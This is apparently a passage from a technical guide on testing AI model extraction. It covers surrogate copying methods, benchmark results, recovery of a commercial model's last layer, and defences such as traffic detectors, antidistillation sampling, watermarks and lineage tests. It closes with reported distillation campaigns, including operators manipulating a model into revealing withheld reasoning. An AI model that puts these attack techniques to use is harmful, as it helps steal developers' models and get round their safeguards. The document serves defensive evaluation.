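The finding about correct labels is not very surprising, because a model usually gets nearly all its own training examples right, so its answers to them are almost the same as the correct labels. The original model used by Jagielski and colleagues had learned from a billion images that the copier did not have, which may be why its answers were slightly more useful than the public labels. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels can be expensive. For medical images, a copier could save a great deal of money by using a model just to label data.

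Unlabelled data can reduce the number of queries a copier needs. In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 surrogate trained on 250 answers alone was 53.35% accurate. Adding the remaining images without labels raised its accuracy to 87.98%, above the 86.51% achieved with 4,000 answers alone. A query count therefore means little unless the test report also states what other data the surrogate used.

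These results affect which data a tester should give the surrogate. Using the original model's training data simulates an insider, or a copier in a field where similar data are public. Unrelated data may make the original look harder to copy than it is. If the owner doesn't know what data a copier would have, the tester can run both versions and report the difference.

### Common faults in published tests

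The review of 47 papers found that few stated a threat model, and some that did never tested it. The reviewers had to infer from the experiments most of what the copiers were assumed to know. They sorted these assumptions into 24 combinations of knowledge about the original model's data, design and outputs. Only papers that share a combination can be compared fairly. The most common combination had at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations had none.

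Leaving out information about pre-training is a serious fault because pre-training can make a large difference, and without that information a reader can't tell how much the surrogate learned from the queries. Twenty-nine of the papers did not report whether their surrogates started from pre-trained weights, and only seven reported this for the original model.

No score appeared in every paper. Accuracy was the most common, but a copy's accuracy is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the original model's. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity alongside accuracy. Some papers measured transferability, the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the original. The permitted change to each image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across the papers, and larger changes fool models more easily, so the transferability scores are not comparable.

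The copier's data can also give the surrogate an unintended advantage if it overlaps with the original's training or test data. The reviewers recommend checking for this, because datasets with different names may contain the same kinds of picture or even the same pictures. The term "data-free" also caused confusion, because some researchers use it to mean that no real data was used at all, while others use it when the surrogate trains only on artificial images, even if the program that made them had learned from real ones.

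Tests on easy tasks may make models seem easier to copy than they are on other tasks. All but two of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10 or one of two collections of small grey images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One method that queried the original model with random noise worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. None of the papers tested the leading image-classifier designs at the time the review appeared.

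Part of a model's behaviour can be easier to copy than the whole, and a test of the whole model can miss this. The review cites an experiment in which researchers copied an image classifier's behaviour on only some of its classes, and the partial copy scored higher than a full copy made with the same budget. If a model has one especially valuable function, its owner should therefore have that function scored separately.

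### Results for language models

Two good chatbot answers to the same question rarely use the same words, so fidelity can't be measured as the share of identical answers. Liu and colleagues instead use BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a small language model computes for the tokens in each text. On their adjusted scale, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0, though scores can fall slightly below 0.

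The main tests of MEA-Bench used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion parameters, as the original and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion, as the surrogate. The tester saw only text. Four-fifths of the query pool came from real chatbot conversations, and the rest from public sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and science. Liu and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests and fidelity on 3,000 open-ended prompts.

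One comparison covered six copying methods at 1,000 queries and four of them at two other query budgets. SeqKD, the simplest, trains the surrogate (the copy) directly on the original model's answers. QEDKS does the same but generates its own queries. Model Leeching keeps only the part of each response that answers the question. SODA, LoRD and GAD also use the surrogate's own answers during training.

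| Method | 100 queries: accuracy / fidelity | 1,000 queries: accuracy / fidelity | 10,000 queries: accuracy / fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeqKD | 60.7% / 0.343 | 61.1% / 0.337 | 60.5% / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% / 0.344 | 61.1% / 0.338 | 61.4% / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% / 0.337 | 61.1% / 0.073 | 56.3% / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% / 0.350 | 59.1% / 0.349 | 57.7% / 0.350 |
| LoRD | Not tested | 57.4% / 0.289 | Not tested |
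| GAD | Not tested | 55.8% / 0.148 | Not tested |

At 1,000 queries, average accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 61.1% and fidelity from 0.07 to 0.35. Model Leeching was among the most accurate methods but had the lowest fidelity, probably because its surrogate was not trained on the original's full responses. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GAD had the best score on school mathematics problems, at 86.1%, and by far the worst on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 35.1%.

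The benchmark does not report what the 8-billion-parameter surrogate scored on these tests before training, or what the original model scored. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 61% is due to the queries, or how close the copies came to the original's score. The surrogate was already a capable chatbot from the same company as the original, so it would have answered many of the questions correctly, and in a similar style, without any copying.

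The results at 100 queries suggest that the surrogate's accuracy before training was close to 61%. SeqKD goes through the answers once and adjusts the weights after every 32 examples, so 100 answers produce only three or four small adjustments, too few to change the surrogate much. Yet all four methods already had an accuracy of about 60% to 62% and a fidelity of about 0.34 to 0.35. If those are roughly the starting scores, 1,000 queries added almost nothing that the benchmark could detect. The lower scores of some methods would then show how much training damaged the surrogate, rather than how little it copied.

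Only one experiment in the benchmark tests the surrogate before it is trained on the original's answers. It used a different pair, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the original and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate, and measured how often they chose the same answer to 508 multiple-choice questions. Before that training, the surrogate agreed with the original on 27.8% of them. After 1,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA surrogates agreed on about 25%, a drop small enough to be chance. QEDKS raised agreement to 46.7%, which is clear evidence of learning. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the original's developer, agreed on 70.5% without any training on the collected answers.

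The ranking of the methods also depends on the models. QEDKS was two points less accurate than SeqKD with the Llama pair but almost six points more accurate with the Qwen pair. Repeating a test on the same pair can also give a different result. Another SeqKD surrogate in the benchmark, with the same Llama models and budget, had an accuracy of 58.3% and a fidelity of 0.374. Its accuracy differs from the main result by nearly three points, more than the gap between the best and fourth-best methods, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. A tester should train several surrogates with different random starts before ranking methods or declaring a pass.

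At 10,000 queries, fidelity fell sharply for SeqKD and SODA, although their accuracy hardly changed. Their surrogates had started to produce repetitive text. For SeqKD, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 12% at 1,000 queries to 46% at 10,000. A copier could keep an earlier version of the surrogate or change the training settings, so the drop in fidelity doesn't mean that the original becomes safer as a copier sends more queries. Liu and colleagues kept each method's settings the same at every query budget, so a determined copier might do better than their results show.

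A copy can also match the original model's wording but have much less of its knowledge. In work cited by the 2025 review, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its style but remained much less factually accurate. This is a good reason to report capability and fidelity separately, as MEA-Bench does for the attacks and ten defences it tests.

### Recovering the parameters themselves

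Some early work recovered the original model's parameters instead of training a surrogate to imitate it. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They had set up these models in their own accounts to stand in for other people's. They needed 650 to 4,013 queries, which took from just over a minute to 35 minutes, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

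The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which have far fewer parameters than a modern neural network. The services also returned very precise confidence scores, which revealed a lot about those parameters. With only the predicted labels, Tramèr and colleagues could still match several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Jagielski and colleagues later recovered the weights of neural networks with a single hidden layer, assuming the copier could see very precise outputs.

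These methods don't scale to large language models, which are far bigger, have more complicated designs and return less precise outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer of several commercial models. This layer converts the model's internal vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For comparison, the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, weights, roughly 2% of the model.

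For less than $20, the team recovered the layer for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The recovered weights were almost identical to the real ones, apart from a mathematical transformation that queries cannot determine. From the layer, the team also learned the length of each model's internal vector, which is a clue to the model's total size. The length was 1,024 numbers for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the team found only this length, at a cost of about $200 and $800. It estimated that recovering the full layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to keep the weights secure.

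OpenAI approved the work in advance and confirmed the results, and the team then deleted the data. The method depended on optional API features that had seemed harmless. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, so the 2024 costs do not apply to current services.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) groups this result with other attacks that steal isolated components of language models. Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and saw no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of a model. They left open whether recovering a layer threatens developers more than distillation, which needs only the answers every customer receives.

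## Testing defences against copying

The MEA-Bench benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers ten defences as well as copying methods. The defences have four aims. Three look for signs of extraction in the incoming queries. Three alter the answers so that a surrogate learns less from them, and three put a provenance signal in the answers so that the owner can later recognise a surrogate trained on them. The last is a lineage test, which queries a finished model to find out whether it descends from the original and requires no change to the service.

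One overall score would be misleading, because a defence can achieve its own aim and fail at all the others. For example, marking a model's answers succeeds if the owner can detect the mark in a surrogate trained on them, even if that surrogate works well.

| Aim | What to measure | Cost to ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spot extraction traffic | Share of extraction traffic flagged, and share of legitimate traffic flagged | Blocked or delayed accounts |
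| Make answers less useful for training | Capability and fidelity of surrogates trained on altered and unaltered answers | Worse or slower answers |
| Mark answers | Strength of the signal in surrogates trained on marked and unmarked answers | Slightly worse answers |
| Prove lineage | How well the score separates copies from unrelated models | None, but a wrong result accuses another developer |

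The defence tests in MEA-Bench used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the original, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate, and 1,000 queries. The surrogate clearly learned something only with QEDKS, which generates its own queries, and not with the other two copying methods, SeqKD and SODA. Several of the results below are therefore hard to interpret, because they test defences against methods that may not have copied anything even without a defence.

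### Spotting extraction traffic

A single extraction query often looks like any other question, so detectors usually examine queries in batches. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare recent traffic with a sample of past legitimate traffic. A small language model turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning. For a window of recent queries x and a reference batch y, the detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

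MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where k is a similarity score, close to 1 for queries with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If both batches come from the same mix of topics, the three terms roughly cancel. If the average similarity is 0.5 within the window, 0.3 within the reference and 0.25 between the two, the result is 0.3.

The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing many pairs of legitimate batches and taking the score that only 5% of the pairs exceed. This requires no examples of extraction. In use, the detector averages a window's score over 20 reference batches. Averaging removes some of the random variation, which is probably why far fewer than 5% of legitimate windows set off the alarm.

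The researchers tested 14 combinations of extraction and normal queries, in windows of 1,500 queries. The detector flagged every window that contained only extraction queries and 0.3% of legitimate windows. When extraction queries made up a tenth of a window, as they might in traffic pooled from many accounts, it flagged 93.7% of windows. When they made up a twentieth, it flagged 59%. When copiers tried to avoid the detector, it missed somewhat more of the most diluted traffic, but their copies were also worse.

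The same detector did much worse in MEA-Bench, although two researchers worked on both studies. It flagged every batch of QEDKS queries but none of the 20 SeqKD batches, in which about four-fifths of the queries came from real chatbot conversations. SEAT, another detector, also flagged every QEDKS batch but only one SeqKD batch. PRADA, which was designed for image classifiers, flagged one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches, and wrongly flagged one of the four legitimate batches.

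The two studies used the same metrics, so the difference must come from the set-up. MEA-Bench used batches of only 50 queries, and small batches make extraction much harder to detect when it is mixed with other traffic. In a smaller comparison by Liu, Guo and Dong, cutting the window from 1,500 queries to 100 reduced detection from 93.6% to 4.8% when a tenth of the traffic was extraction. But windows containing only extraction queries remained easy to detect at every size they tried, and batches of 50 were enough to catch QEDKS.

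The source of the queries is a better explanation. In the June study, extraction queries and normal queries came from different places, such as Wikipedia-derived text for one and film reviews for the other. The SeqKD queries looked much more like ordinary chatbot use. A detector that compares topic distributions cannot detect extraction when the distributions match, however large the batch. The operator would then need other evidence, such as the volume of queries or links between accounts.

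Neither study gives a reliable false positive rate for real customers. MEA-Bench tested each detector on four legitimate batches, and no false alarms in four is consistent with a true rate of up to 53%. The June study tested far more windows, but each came from the same dataset as the reference it was compared with, so its 0.3% rate measures chance variation within one kind of traffic. A law firm that asks only about contracts might look very unusual compared with a chatbot's general traffic, even if it isn't copying the model.

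The reference sample also has to be up to date and free of extraction queries. When extraction queries made up 5% of it, the false positive rate rose to 62.7%. Ordinary traffic changes over time, so an operator has to keep refreshing the sample without letting in queries from someone who is copying the model slowly.

### False alarms among a million accounts

Suppose a service has a million legitimate accounts and a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. One check of every account wrongly flags

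1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 accounts

If another 20 accounts are copying the model and the detector catches them all, only 20 of the 1,020 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing all 1,020 takes 255 hours.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the operator checks every account weekly and the errors are independent, a legitimate account has a 0.999⁵², or about 95%, chance of getting through a year without a false alarm. Around 51,000 legitimate customers would be flagged at least once. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected.

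An alarm from such a detector justifies reviewing an account but is weak grounds for suspending it automatically. A tester would need about 3,000 independent legitimate samples with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%.

### Making answers less useful for training

Antidistillation sampling changes how the original model picks its words. The provider doesn't know what surrogate a copier will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. For each possible output y to a prompt x, the method estimates v(x, y), which is how much training on that output would help the stand-in. In the form given by Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, the provider then answers from the distribution

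p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−λ · v(x, y))

where p is the original model's own distribution and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 nothing changes. If λ · v is 0.7 for one output and zero for another, the first becomes about half as likely relative to the second. In practice, the software makes an approximate version of this adjustment for each token.

Allouah and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter original and a 3-billion-parameter surrogate. They also tested a defence of their own that needs less computation, product of experts, which blends the original's token probabilities with the stand-in's. They scored one surrogate trained on all the answers equally and another trained selectively.

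| Answers | Original's accuracy | Ordinary surrogate | Selective surrogate | Time to generate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 87.2% | About 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | About 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | About 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the ordinary surrogate's accuracy by 23 percentage points and the service's own accuracy by five. When the copier trains selectively, the surrogate loses only about five points too. The service's customers get 40% more wrong answers and wait almost three times as long for a response. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the service lost less than one point, but selective training again recovered most of the accuracy the copier had lost.

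Whether a defence passes a test depends on what the tester assumes about the copier. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, reached the same conclusion about antidistillation sampling by varying only the number of queries and one feature of the API.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested simpler defences that change an answer after the model has written it. The original was Qwen3-14B, the surrogate was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training set had 10,000 prompts. For each defence, Jiang calculated two ratios:

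effectiveness of copying = surrogate's score with the defence / surrogate's score without it

cost to users = 1 − (original's score with the defence / original's score without it)

The nine defences tested included paraphrasing the answers, replacing 5% to 30% of them with wrong ones, cutting long answers short, and removing the reasoning so that only the result remained. Across three benchmarks, the surrogate kept at least 93% of its score in 26 of 27 measurements.

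Some of the defences hurt customers more than copiers. When 30% of the service's answers were made wrong, its score on competition mathematics fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the score of the copier's surrogate model fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. Paraphrasing damaged about a tenth of the service's working code and gave almost no protection against copying.

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect. It cut the surrogate's mathematics score to 31.4%, but it also cut the service's own score to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished answer shouldn't change whether the result is correct, so the deletion may have damaged many of the results or left them in a form the scoring program couldn't read. In either case, the experiment would overstate how much both scores would fall if the defence removed the working and left the results intact and readable.

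Jiang's surrogate was already a capable chatbot before training, but the paper doesn't give its scores from that stage. A ratio close to 1 could therefore mean either that the defence failed or that the surrogate learned little from the original. Jiang does say that the surrogate trained on answers without reasoning did worse than it had before training. A copier who noticed this could discard the copy, so the protection amounts to making the queries useless.

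MEA-Bench's results are similarly mixed. It tested antidistillation sampling, DOGe (which retrains the original model's last layer to make its answers less useful to a surrogate) and trace rewriting (in which a language model rewrites each answer before the customer gets it). The table shows the surrogate's average accuracy on six tests.

| Copying method | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
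| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy by 3.5 points and its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074, where unrelated texts score 0. The other changes in accuracy were around one point or less. Repeating a SeqKD run elsewhere in the benchmark changed accuracy by almost three points, so these smaller changes could easily be noise.

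Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each copying method uses the answers. A simpler explanation is that the surrogate had learned so little through SeqKD and SODA that there was almost no copying for the defence to prevent. The defence had a clear effect only on the one method that had clearly worked. MEA-Bench also doesn't report how the altered answers affected ordinary users, so readers can't judge whether the 3.5 points justified any harm to them.

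Antidistillation sampling lowered an ordinary surrogate's score by 23 points in *The Distillation Game* and by at most 3.5 in MEA-Bench. The data and the metric probably both contribute to this difference. *The Distillation Game* trained and tested surrogates on the same kind of mathematics problem, where a surrogate has to learn to write out the steps. In MEA-Bench, only a small part of the queries were mathematical, and five of the six tests are multiple choice. A surrogate can pick the right option without writing any reasoning, so spoiled reasoning does less harm there. The models differ too, but neither study varied them enough to show how much that matters. DistillGuard did not test antidistillation sampling, so it doesn't contradict either result.

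A newer defence changes the style of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap*, published in November 2026, reports that surrogates still did worse on GSM8K after a paraphrasing program reworded the altered answers. It also points out that earlier studies mostly assumed a naive copier.

### Marking answers so that a copy can be recognised

A provenance signal is meant to reveal copying, not prevent it. Many of these signals use a "green list". Before the model picks each token, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to mark a fixed share γ of the vocabulary as green. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers won't notice this preference, but a surrogate trained on enough of the answers may learn it.

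To test a suspect model, the owner gives it n different pieces of text and uses the key to work out the green list for each. If the suspect had no contact with the marked answers, the average probability g that it gives to green tokens should be close to γ. For a higher g, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, calculate

p = exp(−2n · (g − γ)²)

This p-value is an upper limit on how often an unrelated model would score at least as high by chance. With half the vocabulary green and 1,000 pieces of text, an average of 0.55 gives a p-value of 0.007, but an average of 0.51 gives 0.82. With an average of 0.51, it would take about 23,000 pieces of text to get the p-value below 0.01.

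Favouring green tokens regardless of context makes answers worse, because some of those tokens fit badly. Xu and colleagues therefore use a stand-in for the surrogate, as antidistillation sampling does, and concentrate the mark on tokens to which the stand-in assigns high probability. At the same accuracy on GSM8K, their method gave a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list. They found similar improvements for dialogue and code. A stronger mark is easier to detect but lowers quality more, so a provider has to decide how much accuracy to give up for evidence it may never use.

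Even 0.01 is modest evidence if the owner tests many models. Among 100 unrelated suspects, about one could reach it by chance.

In MEA-Bench, the same method produced no usable signal. For surrogates trained on marked answers, the p-value was 1 with SeqKD and SODA and 0.88 with QEDKS. The marks had little effect on the surrogates' accuracy, as a provider would expect, or on anything else. Xu and colleagues trained surrogates on one kind of task at a time, while MEA-Bench used 1,000 mixed queries. MEA-Bench also trained its SeqKD surrogate only briefly, so the surrogate had little opportunity to pick up a faint preference. Brief training doesn't explain the failure with QEDKS, which did change the surrogate's behaviour.

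The results for Radioactivity, an earlier test for green-list marks, are more worrying. The table gives p-values, so lower numbers are stronger evidence that the surrogate trained on marked answers.

| Copying method | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The QEDKS surrogate in the middle column was trained without any marked answers, yet the test put the probability of its score arising by chance at about one in 40 million. Something other than the mark must have produced that score. An owner who tested only the surrogate trained on marked answers would have thought the evidence overwhelming.

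The third method, GINSEW, hides a regular pattern in the model's word choices. Its scores were all around 10⁻²⁰ or lower, and the highest came from a surrogate trained on unmarked answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that provenance signals don't consistently survive training, but their results support the harsher conclusion that none of the nine combinations of mark and copying method gave the owner usable evidence.

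They also found, in a separate test, that rewriting marked answers before training weakened some signals and lowered the quality of the copy.

Marks have done better in image classifiers. In *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the owner trains the classifier to give chosen answers to a secret set of images. During training, a simulated copy learns from the classifier, and the training program adjusts the classifier until the copy gives the chosen answers too. *T2S* reports much higher detection rates in copies than older marks achieved, with very few false positives. The classifier's accuracy dipped slightly at first and then recovered. Marks may do better here because copies of image classifiers, which often match their originals on more than 90% of inputs, reproduce more of the original's behaviour than the surrogates in MEA-Bench do.

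A secret set of images for which a classifier gives chosen answers is technically also a backdoor. An owner who distributes a classifier marked this way should document the mark, or a customer's scan may report it as an attack.

### Proving lineage afterwards

A lineage test needs no preparation and has no effect on customers. MEA-Bench used a lineage test called DuFFin, which scores a suspect model by how often it agrees with the original on 508 multiple-choice questions. The agreement rates given earlier for the Qwen models come from this test. Liu and colleagues scored three surrogates, along with four control models that were not trained on the original's answers during the experiment.

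| Model | Role | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Control | 0.705 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Control | 0.547 |
| QEDKS surrogate | Copy | 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Control | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Control | 0.278 |
| SODA surrogate | Copy | 0.254 |
| SeqKD surrogate | Copy | 0.252 |

A useful test would score copies higher than controls. Of the 12 pairs of one copy and one control, the copy scored higher in only two, for an AUC of 0.167, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A threshold low enough to flag the QEDKS surrogate would also flag two of the controls.

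The controls make the test look somewhat worse than it is. Three of them come from the original's developer, and one is the model that the surrogates started from. They may share training data with the original, so they are not clearly unrelated to it. Mistral is the only control from another company, and the QEDKS surrogate scored higher than Mistral did. The low scores for SeqKD and SODA may also mean that those surrogates had copied too little for this kind of test to detect.

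The ranking still shows that this kind of score can mislead, because two capable models will often agree when both know the right answer, whether or not one was derived from the other. Without the controls, an investigator might have taken a score of 0.705 as strong evidence of copying.

### False accusations

A wrong result in a lineage test can lead to a public accusation or a lawsuit, and the accuser may not be honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reviewed 16 schemes for settling who owns a model, all of which work in broadly the same way. The accuser submits test inputs with the original model's answers. A judge runs the suspect model on these inputs and rules in the accuser's favour if enough of the answers match.

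The number of matches needed to identify a copy depends on the models that the judge uses for calibration. Setting the threshold at the highest score among independent models catches most copies, but it can wrongly flag another independent model that scores higher. Setting it at the lowest score among known copies makes this error less likely but can miss a slightly altered copy. The judge can also use the average score over both groups.

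Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can prepare test inputs that independent models also answer in the claimed way. They tested six schemes on image models, and the false claims succeeded against all six under the averaged threshold. One target was Amazon's commercial Rekognition service, whose training they knew nothing about. For one scheme, the three thresholds were 25.7%, 42.4% and 59%. Rekognition gave the claimed answer on 68.4% of the test inputs, so it would be wrongly judged a copy even under the highest threshold.

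The experiments assume that the accuser has data similar to the suspect's training data, which is less likely for a model trained on private records. They also cover only image models, so the success rates don't carry over directly to chatbots. But *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims also succeed against newer lineage tests, and it proposes a more specific kind of fingerprint as a remedy.

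An honest accuser can also make a false accusation. Dataset inference, one of the six schemes, checks for signs that the suspect model was trained on the owner's data, but it can flag an independent model that was trained on similar data.

Control models are a partial remedy for both problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's test inputs on them. If the test also identifies these models as stolen, the judge should reject the claim. The judge could also choose the test inputs, where the scheme allows it. Both options cost money, and a determined accuser might try to find out how the judge's models behave, so the researchers recommend limiting how often anyone can bring a claim.

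The choice of controls matters because models much weaker than the suspect will score low for that reason alone and make almost any suspect look like a copy. A fair set of controls includes models of similar ability, models from the same family, and the suspect's base model, if known. For a provenance signal, it should also include surrogates trained on unmarked answers, since that comparison exposed the false result from Radioactivity.

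The number of controls also limits how strong the accusation can be. To show with 95% confidence that the false-accusation rate is below 5%, the investigator would need to test 59 unrelated models and falsely accuse none of them.

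## Copying campaigns against commercial language models

Since February 2026, AI companies and the US government have published figures on what they describe as large campaigns to copy commercial language models. Most of the figures come from the companies making the accusations, and outsiders can't see the traffic records behind them. These figures are still the best public guide to what an extraction test should imitate.

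### What Anthropic reported in February

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed of the early reports. It accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get answers to more than 16 million prompts from Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts.

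| Company | Exchanges | Skills it was after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewording of politically sensitive questions to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

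The individual prompts looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might write. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. A reviewer checking one account at a time would have missed most of these signs.

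Anthropic attributed the accounts using internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It expresses high confidence in these attributions but describes the evidence without publishing the records, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

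Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Later campaigns

Google reported a much smaller figure of more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign targeting the reasoning of its Gemini models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google blames companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. It also describes a memo in which OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

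The largest campaign on record took place in spring 2026. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. The fictional bank in the scope example allows each account 60 requests a minute, enough to send those 26 in under half a minute, so a limit on each account would hardly have slowed this campaign.

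The figures behind Anthropic's average can vary widely, though. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February report came from hundreds of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports further campaigns by seven labs based in China. ThePrint, an Indian news site, lists Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among them. Some labs bought transcripts of other people's conversations with American models. The sellers included proxy services that had saved their customers' exchanges without telling them. Other labs quietly sent their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. In both cases the prompts were real people's questions, and a lab that buys transcripts doesn't need to send any queries. A detector that looks for unusual topics, like those in the MEA-Bench tests, would find very little.

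OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the text in which a model works through a task before answering. OpenAI withholds this text from customers. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning where they could read it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

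Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts that matched the extraction pattern from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. These counts don't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

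OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI declined to provide more information, citing security.

### The joint advisory

In April 2026, a White House memo alleged copying campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as the security association ASIS International reported. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

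It recommends that US AI companies monitor prompts, accounts and networks for suspicious activity, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance or subscriptions that carry the traffic of a whole business. It also recommends that they subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make those answers less useful as training data, and that they share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

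Sharing information makes sense because the agencies say the copiers spread their requests over several providers to avoid notice at any one of them. Altering answers is riskier. Limiting it to suspected accounts protects most customers from the damage such defences did in laboratory tests, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and might never find out why. The advisory also says the copiers run quality checks to detect countermeasures. A test of altered answers therefore needs a copier who inspects them before training, and most published tests don't include one.

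Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. It says DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI has published that model's weights, so anyone can run it and collect its answers without an OpenAI account. The lists are therefore not a reliable record of which models each company copied or when, though these details don't undermine the general accusation, which several companies have made separately.

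### The dispute over distillation

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development when US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the Chinese side was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. This account of the meeting comes from a US official.

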